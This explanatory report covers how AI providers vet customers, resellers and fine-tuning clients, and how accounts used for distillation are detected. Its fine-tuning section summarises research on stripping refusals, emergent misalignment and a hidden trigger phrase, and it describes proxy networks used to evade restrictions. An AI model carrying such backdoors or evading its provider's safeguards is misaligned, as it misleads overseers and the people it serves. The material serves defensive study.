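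A provider might qualify as a counterparty of the Dublin firm, but counterparties in Ireland must be acting for purposes connected with preventing money laundering or terrorist financing, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Implements New Rules Regarding Third-Party Access To Beneficial Ownership Registers*. A provider could perhaps make that case if it suspected the firm of hiding a criminal's money, but probably not if it feared distillation by a competitor in Shanghai. A successful applicant gets a certificate that lasts three years.

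Access to ownership registers has often been worse in practice than the rules suggest. Lamb reported in *UBO registers* that Ireland's register hadn't processed a request since public access ended. The French and Spanish registers required a national ID, which ruled out foreign banks, and Luxembourg's required proof of a transactional link with the company. Lamb runs a company that sells services in this field, so he has an interest in describing the registers as hard to use, but he drew on research by the campaign group Transparency International.

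The newer rules should help, but 18 member states, including France, Spain and Luxembourg, missed the July 2026 deadline to put them fully into national law, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană a cerut României implementarea Directivei privind combaterea spălării banilor*. Meanwhile, a provider can ask the applicant to order an extract of its own entry and have the registrar confirm it.

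From July 2027, some companies from outside the EU will also have to register their owners in a member state, for instance when they buy property or win public contracts. GGI's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (2026) doesn't list buying access to an AI model as a trigger, so the change will help a provider only if the company had to register for another reason and the provider can access the register.

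Chinese company records have become harder to see from abroad. In 2023, overseas clients of Wind, a large Chinese financial data company, reported losing access to details such as shareholdings. A provider can hire investigators in China, but their work has become riskier since China widened its anti-espionage law that year.

Some other places, known as secrecy jurisdictions, keep owners' names from the public by law. If A were incorporated in one of them, the provider might have only the applicant's word and whatever a local lawyer would certify. Honest investors use these places too, often for tax reasons, so incorporating there doesn't show that a company is hiding a restricted owner.

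Even a complete record doesn't help if the provider can't match the names in it. The Chinese surname 张 is usually spelled Zhang on the mainland, Cheung in Hong Kong and Chang in Taiwan, and the different surname 章 is also spelled Zhang. The Russian name Юрий can be spelled Yuri, Yury or Iurii. A strict search will miss some of these spellings, while a loose one will return thousands of unrelated people. Searching in the original script and comparing dates of birth both help. For a Chinese company, the most useful detail is its 18-character registration code, because its English name may appear in several versions.

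### What the UK register now checks

The United Kingdom has made its records more reliable while keeping them open to the public. Since 18 November 2025, company directors and "people with significant control" (roughly the British equivalent of beneficial owners) have had to verify their identity with Companies House, which runs the register.

A year later, 88.1% of companies had met the requirement, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, about 83% of those on the register. These figures count roles, so a person with ten directorships is counted ten times. Verification also led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data, and better detection stopped more than 2,700 suspicious attempts to form companies.

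The checks are meant to ensure that the people who run and control companies "are who they say they are", as the chief executive of Companies House put it. They can't show that the person named as the owner is the real owner, because a nominee with a genuine passport can pass them.

Corporate owners don't have to go through the checks yet. Companies House will introduce requirements for them "at a later date", according to Mondaq's *Confirmation Of Delays In IDV Rollout And Software-only Filing Of Accounts*. If the Dublin firm were in London, the checks would cover its founder but not the Luxembourg company that owns the other half. Companies House has also delayed checks on people who file documents for companies, to November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan*.

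Penalties have been small so far. In September 2026, a London court fined three people between £80 and £307 for acting as directors without verification. Fines of that size will prompt forgetful directors to comply, but they won't deter someone with a valuable connection to hide. Companies House also plans to mark the public register where someone has missed the deadline, so a provider could ask the applicant why.

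### When the answer stays uncertain

The provider will sometimes finish its search without learning who ultimately owns or controls the organisation. For example, it may confirm that A owns 55% of the Luxembourg company but be unable to find out who owns A. It can then ask for more evidence, grant less access, attach conditions or refuse.

Asking for more information is usually the best first step, because an honest applicant may be able to fill the gap with little work for the provider. The provider should specify exactly what is missing, such as a certified list of A's shareholders from the past three months. But the Dublin founder can't make A answer, and a dishonest applicant can use the extra time to prepare a better story. The provider should set a deadline so that the application doesn't stay open for months.

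The provider can also offer a general model with standard safeguards and a low usage limit. The firm can then do most of its ordinary work while the provider watches how it behaves. This is a good option if the provider is worried about exploits. If it is worried about distillation, the usage limit matters more than the safeguards. Reduced access doesn't solve a sanctions problem.

Conditions are most useful when the ownership looks acceptable today but could easily change. If B held 49% of the firm, for example, it could reach the threshold by buying a few more shares. National Law Review suggests that exporters check their contracts for statements about ownership, notice of any change of control, and rights to hold or cancel shipments. An AI provider could require similar statements and notice, a right to suspend the account, and data retention. These terms don't stop an owner who is already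 hidden, but they give the provider clear grounds to end access if it later discovers who the owner is, even without proof of misuse.

Refusing a firm with a gap in its ownership records makes most sense if the capability it wants is highly dangerous or there is a real chance that the law forbids the sale. As a rough example, suppose 100 firms have the same gap and five of them belong to a restricted party. If access is worth €20,000 to each of the 95 honest firms, refusing all 100 costs the honest firms €1.9 million. Refusal prevents €5 million of damage if each of the other five would do €1 million of damage with a model that writes exploits, but only €50,000 if each would do €10,000 of damage with a general model.

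These numbers are invented, and a provider will rarely know how many of its unclear cases are bad. But the Dublin firm wants exploits, so the provider should withhold that capability until it learns who owns A. It could offer the general model in the meantime if it has good reason to think no sanctioned party is involved. It should also tell the founder what evidence would change the decision. He may be able to get it, or may decide to buy out the Luxembourg company.

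### Ethnicity and nationality

A director's Chinese surname doesn't show who owns a company, and it is a poor filter for a reviewer who can't identify the owner. If 500 applicants have a director with a Chinese surname and ten of them have a hidden tie, a reviewer who treats all 500 as suspect will be wrong about 98% of them. The reviewer will also miss firms that use a local front man.

The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows how much harm this kind of suspicion can do. Between 2018 and 2022, the department prosecuted several academics for allegedly concealing ties to China. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2022. When the department ended the programme, it acknowledged that the initiative had fed a perception of bias against people with ties to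 China. Researchers can also lose a project or a job because of a provider's decision, even though a provider has no power to imprison them.

Discrimination can also be illegal. A US civil rights law from 1866 bars racial discrimination in private contracts, and the Supreme Court has held that this includes discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics.

To avoid it, a provider can require every finding of a tie to name a specific link, such as a shareholding, a contract, a payment or a job, and the record that proves it. A reviewer could cite a director's seat on the board of the Shanghai company, as listed in its annual report, but not the director's birth in Shanghai. Everyone in the same risk tier should get the same questions about ownership. When a name matches one on a list, the reviewer should compare dates of birth or other details before treating the applicant as a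 suspect.

The provider can test its reviewers for bias by giving them pairs of invented files that differ only in people's names and birthplaces. If reviewers ask more questions about the files with Chinese names, or give them worse results, that suggests bias. This test doesn't require the provider to collect data on real customers' ethnicity.

A provider has to consider a person's nationality when a law requires it, as the June directive did. Nationality is still poor evidence of ownership, since an Irish citizen may hold shares for somebody in Shanghai.

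Where a company is headquartered is a fact about the organisation, so a provider can reasonably use it to decide which ownership chains to trace first. This will still affect some groups more than others, because firms with Chinese investors probably employ more Chinese people, and those firms' honest applications will take longer. The provider can shorten the wait by accepting documents in Chinese and hiring reviewers who can read them. Those reviewers could also check the original records, where the surnames 张 and 章, both romanised as Zhang, are easy to tell apart.

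## Vetting operators, resellers and fine-tuning customers

Suppose a provider has traced a security firm's owners, checked its staff and approved it to use a model with reduced safeguards. The firm builds a scanning tool on the model and sells it to 400 organisations, including the hospital whose analyst wanted to test its website. The provider knows nothing about these organisations or the 5,000 people in them who use the tool.

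An intruder therefore doesn't have to pass the provider's checks. If the firm asks only for a payment card, he can get the reduced safeguards by subscribing to the tool. Bankers call this the problem of the customer's customer. Only the firm can see who its subscribers are, and it loses revenue if it turns one away.

### Who checks the end user?

The provider could check the tool's users itself, as if they had applied directly. Everyone would face the same standard, and the provider could recognise people it had already banned, which a single operator can't do. But the firm would have to send its customers to a supplier that may also compete with it, and the provider would hold identity records for thousands of people who never chose to deal with it. Checking the 400 organisations instead of the 5,000 people would reduce the work, but the provider would then depend on each organisation to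 control who logs in.

According to Anthropic's programme rules, customers of some outside platforms that run on Claude can apply to Anthropic in their own name for Defense Access or Red Team Access. The platform gives the customer an enrolment link, and the customer links its account and applies.

Alternatively, the provider's contract could require the operator to verify its customers, screen them against sanctions lists, keep records, report misuse and impose the same duties on anyone who resells the tool. The operator is well placed to do this because it talks to its customers and sends them invoices. But it has little reason to be strict unless the provider audits it.

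An audit can show the provider whether the firm is doing the checks, but it is much less likely to find a particular bad user. Suppose the provider inspects the records of 60 users chosen at random. If the firm skipped the checks for 5% of its users, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the firm checked all 5,000 users and ten of them lied successfully, the sample has about an 11% chance of including any of the ten, and their records would probably look fine anyway.

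The provider has a better chance of noticing those ten if the operator labels each request with a code for the person who sent it. OpenAI's API has a field for such a code, which lets OpenAI connect one person's requests without learning their name. OpenAI can then act against that person rather than the operator's whole account. However, someone who can open several accounts with the operator gets a different code for each.

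The operator could also design the product so that users can't direct the model. For example, the scanning tool might accept only a web address and return a list of systems that need repair. The analyst never writes to the model or reads its answer, so an intruder who subscribes can't ask for an exploit.

A malicious user could still scan somebody else's website and use the list of flaws to plan an attack, so the firm should make customers prove that they control a site before the tool scans it. The firm also has to test whether the model will follow instructions planted in the text of a scanned page. An honest analyst, meanwhile, can't ask a follow-up question about a flaw she doesn't understand.

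| Remedy | Who knows the end user | What an intruder must do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider checks users | Provider and operator | Pass the provider's check | Delay, and more identity records to protect |
| Operator checks users under contract | Operator | Pass the operator's check | Depends on the operator's diligence |
| Users can't direct the model | Operator, if it asks | Find a harmful use for a narrow product | A less flexible product |

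For a general model with standard safeguards, a contract is probably enough, since an intruder could get the same help from the provider's own app. It isn't enough for a model that writes exploits on request, because one careless operator could give access to people the provider's vetting would have kept out.

### Anthropic's rules for external use

Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program need separate approval for each customer-facing product or service that uses the reduced safeguards. Anthropic sorts these offerings by how much control the customer has over the model.

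In a managed service, the operator's staff use Claude to do security work for a customer. The customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. For example, a penetration-testing firm might test a bank's network with Claude and then send the bank a report.

In a constrained product, customers use the software themselves but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for these products only for defensive work under Defense Access, and only with data retention switched on. The scanning tool would probably qualify if it only told the hospital what to repair.

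Anthropic calls every other product unconstrained, including any that lets customers prompt the model, and doesn't yet accept applications for unconstrained products. The security firm therefore can't use its own approval to give hospitals a chat assistant with reduced safeguards, though it could still build one with the standard safeguards.

An applicant for a managed service must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. An applicant for a constrained product must explain what the product does, who uses it and how. Both must provide a security contact and the name and title of a company officer who signs off. Naming an officer gives someone at the firm a personal reason to make sure the answers are true. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

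The list of application materials doesn't include the operator's procedure for checking its own customers. Anthropic seems to rely mainly on keeping those customers away from the model, which makes their identity less important but not irrelevant. A finished report from a managed service could contain a working exploit. If the client doesn't own the network that the firm tested, the firm has attacked a third party on the client's behalf and given the client the results. The staff who review the report also need to know that the client had the right to order the test.

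Serving customers without explicit approval breaks the programme's terms and is grounds for removal. Operators can break this rule by accident. On Anthropic's developer console, an organisation approved for internal use must keep customer traffic in a separate workspace without the reduced safeguards, and a developer might connect a product to the wrong workspace. On a Team plan, access covers every user and can't be limited to internal work, so the organisation shouldn't serve customers from that account until Anthropic approves the product.

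### Linking accounts across clouds

An organisation that Anthropic has approved may use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where it has a different account. Anthropic has to know which cloud accounts belong to the organisation it vetted, or it might relax the safeguards for the wrong customer.

To link a cloud account, an applicant signs in to Anthropic's verification portal and enters the account's identifying number or name. It then completes a step inside the cloud account that requires administrator powers, such as running a command or creating a special role. An outsider who copied the account number from an invoice couldn't complete that step. Once Anthropic approves the organisation, the organisation can switch on its tier for the linked account and add more accounts later without a new application.

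Linking an account proves only that the applicant controls it. A contractor who administers a hospital's cloud account could pass the test without owning the account, so Anthropic still needs to compare the name on the account with the organisation that applied.

The provider also needs to see enough of the traffic to look for misuse. On Google Cloud Agent Platform, the customer must accept an extra safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. The rule may be this specific because a customer that forgot one location would leave a gap in what Anthropic can see.

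Anthropic says Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. The Cyber Verification Program requires this review by default. A classifier can flag a penetration tester's request because it looks like an attack, so a person needs to read the surrounding conversation to judge whether it was one.

For now, Anthropic offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations that already have an exemption from its data retention rules. Anthropic had already agreed to do without stored data for these organisations, so Bedrock's limitation changes little for them, though they are also the customers Anthropic can observe least. Other Bedrock customers may be able to apply once Anthropic finishes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its planned system for customer-controlled data storage.

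### What resellers and cloud companies know

On a cloud marketplace, the cloud company has the billing record, while the model provider may see the requests but not the customer's name. If a customer with an ordinary bill sends alarming requests, neither company knows both who the customer is and what they requested unless the two share information.

A reseller buys access in bulk and sells it on, so the cloud company and the provider may both see the reseller as the customer. Its clients may resell the access again. This suits anyone who wants to hide, including a competitor that buys up resold accounts for distillation.

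OFAC can impose civil penalties on an American seller for dealing with a sanctioned party even if the seller didn't know it was doing so. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC about $3 million over 1,339 apparent violations, many of which involved software and services that reached sanctioned customers through resellers. OFAC found that in some programmes Microsoft lacked complete or accurate information about the final customers. Its screening had also missed companies owned by blocked parties, and names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters.

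A provider can require a reseller by contract to check its customers and to cover some of the losses if it fails to do so. The provider must still obey sanctions law itself, so it should at least require the reseller to name its customers on request.

### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the US government proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) described attackers who rent American servers, use them for a crime and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are. Without those records, investigators may be unable to identify the attacker through legal process.

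*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would have required each cloud company to have a written programme for identifying customers. The company would first find out whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a category that includes permanent residents and companies formed in the US. If they all were, the remaining duties wouldn't apply.

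For a foreign customer or beneficial owner, the company would collect a name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. A beneficial owner would be anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. The company would verify identity through documents or other methods before opening the account. It would also need a policy for customers it couldn't verify, such as refusing them or restricting the account, and would keep records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

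The proposal would have required an American cloud company to ensure that each of its foreign resellers ran its own customer identification programme to the same basic standard. For example, a reseller in Singapore would have checked a customer in Jakarta, and the American company would have been responsible for whether the reseller had a proper programme.

The identification duty probably wouldn't have covered someone who only asks a hosted model questions, because the proposal applied to services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". Rented servers fit that definition, but an ordinary model API probably doesn't. A separate duty to report the training of certain large AI models was more relevant to the providers' problem. The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which is broad enough to include fine-tuning.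 But a report would have been required only if the model met technical conditions that the Commerce Department was to set.

The department had received 21 comments on an earlier outline. Some argued that experienced attackers would evade identity checks, and most wanted the department to weigh the costs. Cloud companies did not all collect the same data from customers, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. The department responded by letting companies fit their programmes to their size and risk, and by offering exemptions to those with good practices for deterring abuse.

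As of December 2026, the proposal doesn't appear to have become a final rule, and AGORA lists it as not yet enacted. It rested on two presidential orders, only one of which survives. The surviving order, from January 2021, was the basis for identifying foreign customers, and a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed it when continuing the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The notice also recorded that the president had revoked the October 2023 order, which was the basis for the training reports and for the duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers.

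The department could therefore still finish the part about direct customers, but would probably need new authority for the parts most relevant to AI. The surviving order lets it restrict foreign persons who repeatedly offer American cloud services that attackers use, which could include a careless reseller. The department can use that power only after a pattern of abuse, so it doesn't replace checks at sign-up.

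### Checking two layers down

The November 2026 rule on advanced chips reaches further down the chain of customers than the 2024 proposal. A company that exports such chips to a foreign data centre should now be able to show the government how the data centre checks its own customers. Those checks must include whether parties from restricted countries own or control the customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

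If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives the exporter a reason to ask questions, whereas under most customer checks a seller can benefit from not asking too many. An AI provider could do something similar by refusing to reduce safeguards for any operator that won't explain how it checks its users.

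The duties also continue after the chips are sold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the licence requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including a data centre operator that had no part in importing it. A later change of customers can trigger the requirement, according to Morrison Foerster. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that even when an export needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that certain later uses will need one.

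Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and data centres enough information about their customers' customers. Model providers will have the same trouble if they wait for a problem before asking operators for the right to this information.

The rule does little about the resale of access to models. Its threshold is equivalent to about 758 Nvidia H100 chips, by National Law Review's estimate, and it doesn't cover chips in data centres inside the United States. If a Shanghai company uses a model hosted in Virginia through a reseller in Singapore, only the provider's terms and any sanctions restrict that use.

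Parts of the rule may also be open to legal challenge. Congress still hasn't passed the bill that would give BIS power over remote access, so WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for everything in the rule. The doubt is greatest where the rule governs services on chips already abroad.

### The parallel with correspondent banking

Banks have dealt with their customers' customers for decades. A small bank in Kenya that wants to send dollars abroad may open an account with a large bank in New York. The New York bank, called the correspondent, then processes payments for the Kenyan bank's customers without meeting them.

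FATF's thirteenth recommendation requires a correspondent bank to understand the other bank's business and reputation, assess its controls against money laundering, get approval from senior management and agree which bank is responsible for what. FATF doesn't expect the correspondent to check every customer of the other bank. But if those customers can use the account directly, the correspondent must satisfy itself that the other bank has checked them and can supply the information on request.

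Anthropic draws a similar line between operators that keep customers away from the model and operators that let customers prompt it.

The comparison fails because the Kenyan bank has a licence, a legal duty to check its customers and a regulator that can punish it for not doing so. A software firm usually has none of these, so the provider's audit may be the only outside check on it. An international transfer also normally carries the names of the payer and the recipient, which the New York bank can screen, while a request to a model can arrive without a name.

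The provider may at least be able to read the whole request. But nobody can recover an exploit once the customer has copied it, whereas banks can sometimes freeze or recover money after a suspicious transfer.

Banking also shows that companies may drop intermediaries when they fear liability for customers they can't see. *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the number of correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Low profits were part of the reason, as was the cost of checking banks in places with weak controls. AI providers could likewise drop every small reseller in East Africa rather than work out which ones are careful. Regulators could reduce that risk by judging providers on whether they made reasonable checks, instead of punishing them for every bad customer that slipped through.

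### How fine-tuning can make a model less safe

Fine-tuning customers pose a different problem because they change the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies requests and the answers it wants, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies requests and a grader, usually a program that scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

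The provider trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning changes the same weights and can erode that training. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even ordinary, harmless data can do this to some extent, so a customer can weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

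The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security class. If a security firm wants to fine-tune a model on its archive of past incidents, the archive will be full of insecure code, and whether training on it causes trouble may depend on how the firm presents that code.

Microsoft researchers led by Mark Russinovich reported in February 2026 that reinforcement training on a single request was enough to weaken the safeguards in each of 15 open-weight models. The result may not carry over fully to a provider's service, because those models were fairly small and a company that hosts its own model can add defences around it. But it suggests that limiting the size of the training file offers little protection.

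Teaching a model a dangerous skill seems to be harder than removing its refusals. In 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user might achieve. That version still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI didn't class as highly dangerous in either field. This is reassuring about gpt-oss, but much less so about the frontier models of late 2026, which start with far stronger skills.

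### Checks on fine-tuning customers

When the university laboratory asks to fine-tune a model on "infection data", the provider should vet the customer first, because if the customer fails, no further checks are needed. The provider needs to know who runs the project, who pays for it and whether the laboratory has the right to use the data. It should check these more carefully than it would for a chat account, since the laboratory may use the finished model for years.

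The next step is to check the training data. Software can screen the whole file, and an expert can read a sample along with anything the software flags. A file that describes a disease of wheat is probably little cause for concern. If the file describes how changes to a human virus affect its spread, the project needs a biosecurity review before any training begins. With reinforcement fine-tuning, the expert should also read the grader, because training on harmless-looking requests can teach the model something dangerous if the grader rewards it.

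The provider has to consider what a fine-tuning file teaches as a whole and whether it fits the customer's stated purpose, as well as reading the examples one at a time. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies et al., 2025) showed that a customer can get harmful behaviour from training examples that each look innocent.

Some customers, such as hospitals with patient records, can't let outsiders read their data. The provider could run the screening software in a protected environment and show a reviewer only the flagged passages, with names removed. If the customer refuses this, the provider could decline to train its most capable models on the data.

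After training, the provider should run the same tests on the fine-tuned model and the original. The tests should cover refusals, dangerous skills and behaviour on subjects outside the fine-tuning data, because coding tests alone would have missed the problem in the insecure-code experiment. The provider should explain any large difference between the two models, even if the fine-tuned model passes every fixed threshold.

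Tests can still miss a problem. In another of Betley's experiments, the model misbehaved only when the request contained a particular phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing. The provider should therefore keep running its separate classifiers on the model's traffic. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change these classifiers, though they can miss harmful content that the model has learned to disguise.

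The provider then has to decide who may use the model. It can limit access to the account it vetted and a list of named researchers, and require a new approval before the laboratory shares the model with a company or offers it to the public. These limits work only while the model stays on servers that the provider or a trusted cloud company controls. If the laboratory can download the weights, the provider can't watch how people use the model or switch it off.

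Finally, the provider should test again after every further round of training, even one that adds only a little data, and after moving the fine-tuning to a newer base model. A new test also makes sense if the laboratory connects the model to equipment that orders DNA, or if the project gets new users or a new owner. A model that hasn't changed doesn't become more dangerous with time, but it may need a new test if testers have learned about a weakness they didn't know to look for the first time.

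Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version, with legal duties of its own, if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Hardly any fine-tuning customers come close to that threshold, so they will rarely have those duties, which gives the original provider more reason to check what they do.

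### What providers have committed to

When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning for its o4-mini model in May 2025, it limited the service to verified organisations. Verification doesn't show what the training data contain or who will use the fine-tuned model.

Companies' published safety frameworks could make such conditions more durable. Nvidia, for example, appears to have committed to limiting fine-tuning at will, but the frameworks tend to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them against 65 criteria from established risk management. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk treatment, which includes measures against misuse, was 21%.

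These scores rate only written commitments. A company might check its fine-tuning customers carefully without promising to, but outsiders couldn't hold it to that. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", or commit the company to develop a safeguard later. A promise to apply "appropriate" controls to fine-tuning would allow almost anything, so it would be much harder to check than a promise to train frontier models only for verified organisations and to test every finished model before release.

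Specific promises also carry more legal risk. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although according to the evaluation it's unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of fines gives companies a reason to keep their commitments on fine-tuning vague, unless regulators or customers insist on specifics.

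## Finding hidden ties after access has begun

When a provider approves a customer, it relies on what was true that day. Suppose the Singapore company that wanted $45,000 of API access a month sent an official record showing that its two founders owned it, and the provider approved it. Four months later, the founders could sell 60% of the shares to a company in Shanghai. Or they might have been working for a restricted party all along, without any record of it.

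Someone else can also use a customer's account without the customer's knowledge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Some ties become apparent only once someone uses the model. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher working on drugs based on animal venoms gave Claude information which revealed that the work belonged to a state-supported research programme. A search of company registers wouldn't have found this tie. Anthropic banned the account in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions.

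### What providers look for

Providers and US agencies have publicly described several kinds of warning sign. Each one can also have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What it may suggest | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment or technical details | One party runs many accounts | An agency manages accounts for its clients |
| Coordinated timing | One system controls the accounts | Several firms run large jobs overnight |
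| High volume | Distillation or resale | A product has become popular |
| Repeated request patterns | Someone is collecting training data | An app puts every question into the same template |
| Mismatch with the stated purpose | An undisclosed user or project | The company has changed its business |

A single request often reveals little. For example, Anthropic published a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many honest customers might want. The prompt became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability, arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

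### Anthropic's case against three laboratories

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies wanted the answers for distillation. The table gives Anthropic's account of each campaign. "Metadata" means information that accompanies a request, such as when and where it was sent, but not its text.

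| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

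DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. In some of the cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The laboratories used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts, to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

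Accounts in the three campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges each. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. A busy office worker could easily send that many messages in the same time, so a provider that examined accounts one at a time might have missed most of these.

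In response, Anthropic built software to recognise distillation and coordinated accounts, and shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud companies and authorities. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It also began work on making Claude's outputs less useful for training other models.

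### What outsiders couldn't verify

Anthropic said it had high confidence in each attribution but didn't publish logs, payment records or error rates. It had good reasons to keep some of this private, since the details could expose customers and help future distillers avoid detection. But outsiders have to trust Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips.

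The evidence also seems stronger for some claims than for others. Metadata that matches an employee's profile suggests that the employee used the account, but doesn't show who ordered the work. A match with a product plan is weak evidence by itself, because AI companies release models so often. Anthropic didn't explain how it separated distillation from unrelated requests in the same networks, and the method it used could affect the totals.

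Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they gained, either. Klein called the improvement "meaningful" and "substantial" but said Anthropic couldn't measure it precisely. The three companies hadn't replied to Fox News when it published its story.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made similar accusations on 12 February in a memo to a US House committee. It said people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to passages quoted by The News. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI had been raising the issue privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026).

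Google reported the same day that it had disrupted attempts to copy Gemini. One set of more than 100,000 prompts was meant to make the model reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed. Google said in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) that such attempts came from private companies "all over the world".

A provider that looked only for Chinese ties would miss some companies that train their own models on its outputs. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

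### The Alibaba campaign and the US advisory

In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

In September, Anthropic reported over 151 million exchanges for May to July. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of them came after 5 June, by which time Anthropic was about to report the campaign to the Senate. But Anthropic may have later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, in which case the number after 5 June could be lower.

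Anthropic said that bans did little to slow Alibaba, which quickly moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so correctly flagging an account may not identify everyone using it. Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since its February post.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies Anthropic had already named publicly.

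The advisory lists which models each company allegedly copied, which is more detail than the government had given before. But at least one date looks wrong, because the agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. This may be a small slip, but it is a reason to want the evidence behind the rest of the list.

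### China's reply and later evidence

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that distillation was "a common practice" among AI companies, including American ones. It accused the United States of double standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). None of the six companies immediately responded to Shepard, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026). Moonshot had told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

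The ministry's reply is fair about distillation, since a company can distil its own model without deceiving anyone, but it doesn't address the fake accounts.

The best independent evidence came in November, when Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters found that Chinese companies and universities commonly used American models to produce training data, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. This makes the accusations more plausible but doesn't confirm who ran any particular account. The article also notes that distillation isn't illegal.

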